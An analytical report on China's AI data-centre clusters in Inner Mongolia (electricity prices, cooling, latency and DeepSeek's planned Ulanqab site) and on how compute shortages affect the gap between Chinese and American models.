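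Inner Mongolia's AI computing capacity reached 297 EFLOPS by mid-2026, the most of any province, according to Inner Mongolia News' *算力规模全国第一后* (2026). That was about 14% of the national total. Capacity grew very fast in both the region and the rest of the country in the first half of the year.

Nearly all of this capacity is in two places. The Horinger district near Hohhot, the regional capital, had 150 EFLOPS in 62 data centres. Based on Epoch AI's satellite study, Huawei's campus there may account for more than half of that. Ulanqab, a smaller city closer to Beijing, had 165 EFLOPS in mid-2026 and 190 by October.

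Planned computing capacity in Ulanqab is far larger than what is running. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that in August the energy company Envision completed a building there, which the company says can run a million AI chips and deliver at least 1,000 EFLOPS. But the whole city had less than a fifth of that computing capacity in October, so the building must have been mostly empty. Counts of racks under contract are also unreliable. Two state outlets, writing two days apart in October, put the total at over 5 million and over 7 million.

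### The electricity bill

Renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua. Estimates of the price in eastern China vary. Inner Mongolia Daily's *绿电作笔，内蒙古“算”启未来* (2026) says power in the region costs almost half as much as in China's largest cities, which implies about 0.70 yuan in those cities. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) cites a report that data centres in Hohhot pay a third of the Beijing price, which implies about 1.05 yuan in Beijing.

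A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year, including its cooling, uses:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 876 million kilowatt-hours

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| 0.35 yuan (Inner Mongolia) | 307 million yuan |
| 0.70 yuan (large cities, lower estimate) | 613 million yuan |
| 1.05 yuan (Beijing, higher estimate) | 920 million yuan |

Moving the centre to Inner Mongolia would therefore save 300 million to 600 million yuan a year. Sending data back would cost a tiny fraction of that, judging by the Jinan–Beijing line, which Fang Lei told the China Securities Journal rents for at most 300,000 yuan a year.

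Electricity makes up more than half of a large data centre's running costs, according to Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026). This figure must exclude the chips, which cost far more than the electricity. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts. At that draw, an hour's electricity costs 0.46 yuan in Inner Mongolia and 1.37 yuan at the higher Beijing price, while the chip rents for about 16 yuan an hour. A landlord who supplies only buildings and power therefore has good reason to seek cheap electricity, but it makes sense for a developer short of chips to pay Beijing prices to get them sooner.

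Cheap electricity is more valuable to users of domestic chips because these chips need more power for the same work. Epoch's estimates for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts per Ascend chip, which has a lower rated speed than an H100. The next table applies these figures, excluding cooling, to the two ways of pre-training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 90 days, with 3,700 H100s or 5,700 Ascend 910Cs.

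| Chips | Electricity | Cost at 0.35 yuan | Cost at 0.70 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 H100s | 10.4 million kWh | 3.6 million yuan | 7.3 million yuan |
| 5,700 Ascend 910Cs | 18.5 million kWh | 6.5 million yuan | 12.9 million yuan |

The Ascend run uses nearly 80% more electricity, but powering it in Inner Mongolia still costs less than powering the Nvidia run would in a large eastern city. Both electricity bills are small compared with the 130 million yuan it would cost to rent the H100s, but the difference between them adds up in clusters that run for years. Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. If those chips used as much power each as Horinger's, they would draw about 75 megawatts in total.

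The national subsidy for centres with domestic chips weakens the incentive to move west. If it paid half of a centre's electricity bill in either location, it would halve the saving from moving.

### Connection, cooling and land

A site needs enough power as well as a low price. Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026) describes a data-centre park in Ulanqab with a direct line from a wind farm 16 kilometres away. The project combines 300 megawatts of wind and solar capacity with 45 megawatts of storage, and the park uses 848 million kilowatt-hours of its output a year. That averages 97 megawatts, almost exactly the load in the example above. The wind and solar capacity needs to be about three times the average load because the wind drops and the sun sets. The storage could supply less than half of the average load, so the park still needs the grid on a calm night. The city has approved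 14 such direct connections, with 5.46 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

Large training runs are demanding for a power grid because thousands of chips compute and pause together. Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that data centres now "require the grid to be custom-designed for them".

Computing companies on the western Inner Mongolian grid used 4.8 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 79% more than a year earlier. This is an average load of 1.1 gigawatts. By Horinger's ratio, 300 EFLOPS of Ascend 910Cs would need about 600 megawatts before cooling, so the region uses enough electricity for its official capacity to be plausible. Ordinary servers and cooling could account for the rest.

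Natural cooling works for more of the year in some parts of Inner Mongolia than in others. Xinhua's figure for the region, nearly ten months a year, is true of Ulanqab, where the average temperature is 4.3 degrees Celsius, but Hohhot averages 7.7 degrees and gets only about six months, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *草原上崛起算力之城* (2026).

Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by what its computers use. Ulanqab's centres stay below 1.2, and Inner Mongolia News' *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026) puts the best at 1.1. Wang Zhaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's data centres, says that natural cooling there saves 30% of the power. If so, a centre with a PUE of 1.2 in Ulanqab would have one of about 1.7 elsewhere, which seems more typical of an older air-cooled building than a new one. Sugon reports only 4% overhead for its liquid-cooled cluster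 in Zhengzhou, a warmer city outside the eight hubs. As liquid cooling spreads, a cold climate will probably matter less relative to the price of power.

Ulanqab has plenty of land and sits on stable basalt with few earthquakes. The data-centre company VNET (世纪互联) has planned a 1.3-gigawatt data-centre site there, covering about 73 hectares. It began building in March 2024 and delivered the first part that October. Customers charge heavy penalties for delays, so builders use prefabricated sections, and Alibaba's fastest building took four and a half months. In autumn 2026, 22 computing projects were under construction in one Ulanqab development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers.

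Local subsidies seem to matter less than electricity. 廉 reports that Hohhot budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 20 million for vouchers to use AI models. The whole budget is less than half of what one 100-megawatt centre saves on power, by the lower estimate. Hohhot also has a 3-billion-yuan industry fund, which could influence where a supplier builds a factory. Subsidies may matter more in cities without such cheap power. Jiujiang, on the Yangtze in central China, subsidises computing and electricity and is lobbying for cheaper power, according to 张璐璐 and 徐午馨 (2026).

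### Which work can move

Pre-training can run in a distant cluster because the constant exchanges between chips stay inside it. Occasional transfers to other cities are manageable even when they are large. A link from Hohhot to Beijing carries 1 terabit per second on a single wavelength. The full training state of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 25.6 terabytes, could cross it in three and a half minutes if nothing else used that wavelength.

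Inference is more varied. A signal takes 2.1 milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing, or 4.2 for a round trip. DeepSeek's service on Ascend chips takes a median of 277 milliseconds to begin answering a long prompt, so a chatbot user in Beijing would not notice the difference. Latency from Hohhot to Shanghai and Guangdong is at most 20 milliseconds. Even if that figure is one-way, the round trip adds at most 40 milliseconds.

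The delay matters more when a program makes many requests in sequence. An AI agent that queries a database in Shanghai 100 times, waiting for each answer, would lose 4 seconds if it ran in Hohhot but only 0.2 seconds if it ran in a centre 1 millisecond away from the database. Robots and vehicles that need a decision within a few milliseconds can't rely on a distant centre.

Local officials describe the division of work similarly. Inner Mongolia Daily's *从“中国云谷”到“绿色算力高地”* (2026) says that Hohhot can support the Yangtze delta with computing that doesn't have to happen in real time. The city trains self-driving models for companies in the delta and renders films for Guangdong, but its officials also want financial work from the much closer Beijing region. Beijing supplied work for 75 of Ulanqab's 190 EFLOPS in October.

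### The clusters near Beijing and in Guangdong

Some of the computing in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region is much closer to customers. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres, according to Xinhua. They serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and handle real-time work for Beijing's internet and technology firms. Companies there give up cheap power, but they get shorter delays and can send an engineer to the site the same morning.

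Guangdong is too far from Inner Mongolia to use it the way Beijing does. Planners put the province's official cluster in Shaoguan, in the north, rather than in Guangzhou or Shenzhen. Dense AI computing is already putting noticeable pressure on energy use in the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, an official of the Guangdong High Performance Computing Society said in the society's *凝智笃行赋能绿色算力* (2026). Shenzhen's voucher rules nevertheless encourage keeping some capacity local, and local clusters are still useful for smaller jobs such as post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

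Guizhou is the more natural western partner for Guangdong, and it plans to expand its computing capacity from just over 150 EFLOPS to 190 in 2026. Chongqing's computing plan includes a base further west, in Xinjiang, which would have a cluster of at least 10,000 cards.

### DeepSeek's planned site

DeepSeek's plans for Ulanqab are the best-known example of a leading developer moving its machines west, though the company has not confirmed them. From July 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was considering a data centre of about 1 gigawatt, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek also advertised for a senior engineer to run and maintain a data centre in the city. But in August, several sources told China Daily that the company and the local authorities had only been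 in talks. DeepSeek was then renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site it was building in Inner Mongolia. If a 950DT is half as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, those chips would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the same as Epoch's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 240 megawatts, which is consistent with Bloomberg's description of the chips as only part of the site's eventual capacity.

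The chips may take more than a year to arrive because Huawei lacks enough advanced memory and has other customers to supply. The wait also affects DeepSeek's customers. 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that DeepSeek expects to cut the price of its V4-Pro service substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in quantity.

DeepSeek meant to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Later reports that it would pre-train V5 on Ascend 950 chips seem to conflict with this. DeepSeek may have changed its plans after finishing its new Ascend software, or it may plan to train V5 on other chips of the same generation. The second explanation fits the dates better, because the Ulanqab site may not open until V5 is finished.

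The chips' rated speed would allow training there later. At 17% of their 8-bit rating, 160,000 of them could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the size assumed earlier for V5, in about three weeks. DeepSeek would first need a network that could connect them for a single training run, which a cluster built to answer separate users does not need.

Inference is also a good reason to build where electricity is cheap, because it continues for as long as people use the models. Electricity for a site that drew 1 gigawatt all year would cost about 3.1 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia and at least 6.1 billion in a large eastern city.

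### Do the developers move too?

Chinese developers already routinely train models on machines in western China. Moonshot and DeepSeek train models on servers in Inner Mongolia, according to China Daily, and the carmaker XPeng trains its driving software there. China Mobile trains its Jiutian models in Hohhot on a cluster of about 20,000 cards, more than 89% of them domestic. The cluster is rated at 6.7 EFLOPS. If that rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster could pre-train a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about two months at 30% utilisation.

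The companies behind the leading models remain in eastern cities. Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance are in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. Local governments there also pay to keep them. Beijing and its districts issue vouchers for computing and data, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

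Most of the new western jobs are in construction and maintenance. DeepSeek's advertisement was for an operations engineer, and Ulanqab's vocational college works with Huawei and others to train people in data-centre operations and network security. China Telecom expects its planned investment of over 10 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia to create about 1,500 jobs, about one for every 7 million yuan.

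Officials in Inner Mongolia want the region to do more than sell electricity and computing. Bao Gang, the head of the regional government, compares selling electricity to selling wheat and selling computing to selling flour, and says the region now has to make bread. So far it has mostly gained small businesses and support work. A business park in Horinger has attracted 40 small companies that make short AI dramas, videos and software agents, and other firms in the area label data or test chips for Cambricon and Hygon.

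The local market for computing is also small. Hohhot's trading platform handled 126 million yuan of business in roughly its first year and a half. At November rental prices for H100s in Beijing, that would buy about 8 million chip-hours, which Hohhot's machines could supply in less than three days. Most of the capacity evidently serves its owners or customers with private contracts, many of them based elsewhere.

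Better networks may even give companies less reason to move researchers west, because someone in Beijing can start an experiment in Ulanqab, watch its loss curve and stop it with no noticeable delay. Hardware engineers have more reason to be near the machines, especially when a new cluster fails every day, but a company can send a few of them without moving its laboratory.

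## Do the clusters change how fast Chinese models advance?

During 2026, the best public Chinese models trailed the best American ones by two to eight months, depending on how the gap is measured. A larger cluster lets a Chinese developer train a bigger model in the same time, but the gap has stayed fairly narrow even though American laboratories have far more computing power. Computing shortages have had a clearer effect on release schedules and customer access. Tencent has postponed its next model, and in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them.

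### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability index. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including some that aren't public. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks models' cyberattack skills, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index compares scores on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

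| Source | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months between US and Chinese models (range 4 to 14) |
| The Next Web, on Stanford's index | March 2026 | 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, between US and Chinese models |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, cyberattack tasks only |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

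The Stanford percentage is hard to interpret because Arena scores have no natural zero. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The index compares the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier gaps were measured differently, on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the American lead has shrunk.

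The choice of tests explains much of the remaining disagreement. V4-Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two countries' models were almost level in mathematics, where V4-Pro scored 97% on one competition test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

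CAISI combines such results by estimating an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4-Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as good. GPT-5.5 would solve a task roughly 93% of the time if V4-Pro solves it half the time.

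*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private tests probably measure the gap better, because developers can tune a model to public tests, and public test questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident.

The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). But in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included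 tasks in which a model is given a software flaw and has to write a working attack. On three of AISI's simulated networks, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, soon matched a model that Anthropic had released in June.

Even for one model on one index, the lag depends on the end date chosen. An American model first reached K3.1 Pro's score on about 1 September. Customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, a lag of 52 days, and download it from 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December no other open-weight model had overtaken it, so Raschka counts 93 days. A lag measured this last way grows daily until a better model appears, which makes Chinese developers look best just after a major release.

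The gap measured in index points also varies. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In November its score was 46, and Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, had 43, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index, so K3.1 Pro's lower score doesn't mean it got worse. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of the increase in the gap is probably real, because American companies had released new models in the meantime.

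Raschka's comparison leaves out Qwen4-Max because its weights are closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in Alibaba's own results, the model beat Opus 5.5 on one coding test by 75.7 to 74.2 and lost on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 48.5 to 59.6. But *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) gives Opus 5.5 a score of 66.4 on the same test. A model's score can change with its instructions, tools or token limit.

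According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months and 8 index points on average since January 2026. The frontier had earlier risen by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier has therefore probably sped up, so a lag of the same length now represents a larger difference in ability.

All these measures compare public models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had its model at K3.1 Pro's level three months before release, Moonshot was about six months behind what Anthropic's researchers could use. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't measure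 the private gap.

### What does a larger cluster change?

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, on chips rated at 0.78 PFLOPS, slightly faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 4.27 × 10⁷ seconds, or 495 days

| Chips | Utilisation | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Operations possible in 90 days |
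|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 495 days | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30,000 | 30% | 165 days | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 30% | 49 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 20% | 74 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

A 495-day run wouldn't make sense for a developer, because at 14 points a year the frontier would rise by 19 points in that time, nearly as much as separates GPT-4o from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Developers decide how long they can wait, and the cluster limits how large a run they can finish in that time. In 90 days, 10,000 of these chips could do a run nearly twice the size of V4-Pro's. With 100,000 chips, the run could be ten times larger than with 10,000, or about seven times if utilisation fell to 20%. The national scheduling platforms don't raise this limit, since each job still runs at one site.

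A larger run doesn't guarantee a better model, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 show.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
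| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored slightly lower. However, xAI is an extreme case, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 used. Epoch also labels its compute estimates for both of those models speculative.

GPT-5 is a better comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking, which used about a sixteenth as much computing. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly in line with the growth of the largest training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If computing were all that mattered, a developer with 1/R of the leader's computing would lag by:

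lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(4)

For R = 16, the lag is two years, but Kimi K2 Thinking came out about seven months after OpenAI's o3, the first American model to pass Kimi's score. Moonshot must have made up most of the difference in other ways, such as using more efficient methods and learning from others' work.

### Experiments, post-training and customers

The final pre-training run uses only a small part of a leading laboratory's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than China's official national total. At 35% utilisation, those chips could have repeated GPT-5's estimated training computation in about 31 hours. The rest of the year's computing was available for experiments, post-training and answering users.

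Experiments help researchers choose a model's design and training data. Suppose a laboratory sets aside 5,000 of the 0.78-PFLOPS chips for experiments, and a serious test of an idea takes 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the large run above. At 30% utilisation, the laboratory can run one test a day, while a rival with 50,000 of the same chips can run ten. The smaller laboratory has to guess which ideas deserve a test, or test them on smaller models and risk getting results that don't hold for large ones.

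Shared computing could help here, because separate experiments can run in different places. A cluster of 500 chips could do one of these tests in ten days, and ten such clusters could test ten ideas at once. The obstacles would be incompatible chips and companies' reluctance to run their newest methods on someone else's machines.

Post-training can also produce large gains. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of the K3 model Moonshot released in July, cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. Moonshot achieved this in about three months without pre-training a new model.

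Reinforcement learning competes for chips with serving customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A company short of chips can serve fewer people, train more slowly or raise prices. A week later, Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other companies serve it on their own chips, though Moonshot could lose customers to them.

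Losing customers can also slow a developer's later models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post by the researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback. A developer collects less of that feedback if it turns users away or if they use its models through other hosts.

Larger companies have also reported delays. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November 2026 that its next-generation model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes the slowdown to US chip controls. Tencent's managers had said earlier that they could not get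 enough GPUs, which fits this explanation, though a late model can have other causes.

The pattern of releases also fits a shortage. From late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in late October, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, the faster and cheaper kind, according to 佘. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagships in September and October. Some critics instead explained the quiet period by arguing that Chinese developers depended on distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and that American companies had recently made this harder.

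### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have adapted to scarcity by designing models that need less arithmetic and memory. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 71 billion, or 3%, for each token (一水, 2026, *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*). DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5% two years earlier. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 63 days on 10,000 of the 0.78-PFLOPS chips. A dense model with as many parameters would take almost six years, but the actual saving is smaller because a developer without sparse experts would train a much smaller dense model.

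Qwen4-Max is the same size as its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, but scored nine points higher on the Intelligence Index, and running the tests cost 67% less. In Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The model used about 35% fewer tokens, so the cost per token must have fallen by about 40%. Some of that drop could be a price cut rather than a saving in computing.

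More efficient attention mainly saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token, and a long conversation can fill much of a chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Cross, Moonshot says Kimi K3's design shrinks this cache by up to 75%. Some of K3's layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. If three layers in four did this, the cache would shrink by nearly 75%, and the same memory could hold almost four times as many long conversations. This is especially valuable in China, where HBM is the scarcest part of an AI chip.

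Training at lower precision saves memory and time, but Ascend chips before the 950 series do not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Such savings can replace a lot of hardware, but they help a developer against its rivals only until the rivals adopt them. Suppose an American laboratory has 16 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. If the Chinese laboratory finds a way to get three times as much from each chip, the effective gap falls to about five times. Once the American laboratory copies the method, the gap returns to 16 times. Copying is easy when a developer publishes its model's weights, because they reveal most of the design, though not the training data.

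American companies seem to have kept up on efficiency. CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, could solve. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison uses each company's prices, so it measures efficiency only roughly, but it does not suggest an advantage large enough to offset a sixteenfold difference in computing.

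### What could happen by 2028?

Some analysts expect the compute gap to widen the model gap. They can point to Tencent's delay and to Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's share of computing relative to Nvidia's will shrink by 2028. The formula for the lag gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. China's official AI capacity grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. If the leading American laboratories keep growing fourfold a year and Chinese developers match their country's rate, the lag increases each year by:

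12 × ln(4 ÷ 2.5) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 4 months

A lag of seven months at the end of 2026 would become about 11 months at the end of 2027 and 15 at the end of 2028. If the American laboratories slowed to threefold growth, the lag would grow by only about two months a year. A slowdown is possible, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the world's supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that supply to limit their growth within a few years, unless chip production speeds up.

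On this view, Chinese developers would postpone more flagship models in 2027 and fall behind first on private tests and long tasks. Alibaba expects faster growth in 2028, which suggests that the shortage could ease that year. American laboratories would be growing too, so this wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

Other analysts expect efficiency and learning from rivals to keep the gap narrow, and the record so far supports them. Lambert finds it "surprising" that closed models haven't pulled further ahead, given the difference in computing power, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the post. Developers who are behind can skip many failed experiments by using ideas that published papers have shown to work, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. If these advantages last, the lag should stay between about three and eight months in 2027 and 2028.

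It is uncertain how much of the catching up depends on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own designs, including a new optimiser, hybrid linear attention and a new framework for sparse experts. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro's progress after American companies had strengthened their defences refutes the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. The progress is good evidence against that idea, but Moonshot could have used data it had collected earlier. Future releases will be a better test. If American companies keep their best models for internal use, rivals will be unable to copy those models' answers, and the gap between publicly available models could stay small while the gap between the companies' internal models grows.

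Predictions that the gap will soon disappear have been less accurate. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. That day, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Lambert thinks that even at similar scores, closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones.

Using good models widely may also matter more than having the best one. Lambert expects companies to adopt open models for repetitive automated work and says the long-term path of these models depends more on economics than on ability. Such work seldom needs the newest model, so a low price could outweigh a lag of six months. China is already automating its factories on a large scale, and installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in the latest year that Stanford's AI Index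 covers. The national computing network suits wide use of models, since most of its known customers already run small jobs.

If deployment matters most, Chinese companies should gain customers and revenue in 2027 and 2028 even if their models stay behind. China's six leading AI companies currently earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Wider use would help pay for later training runs, but until chip supply improves, serving each new customer also leaves less computing power for training.
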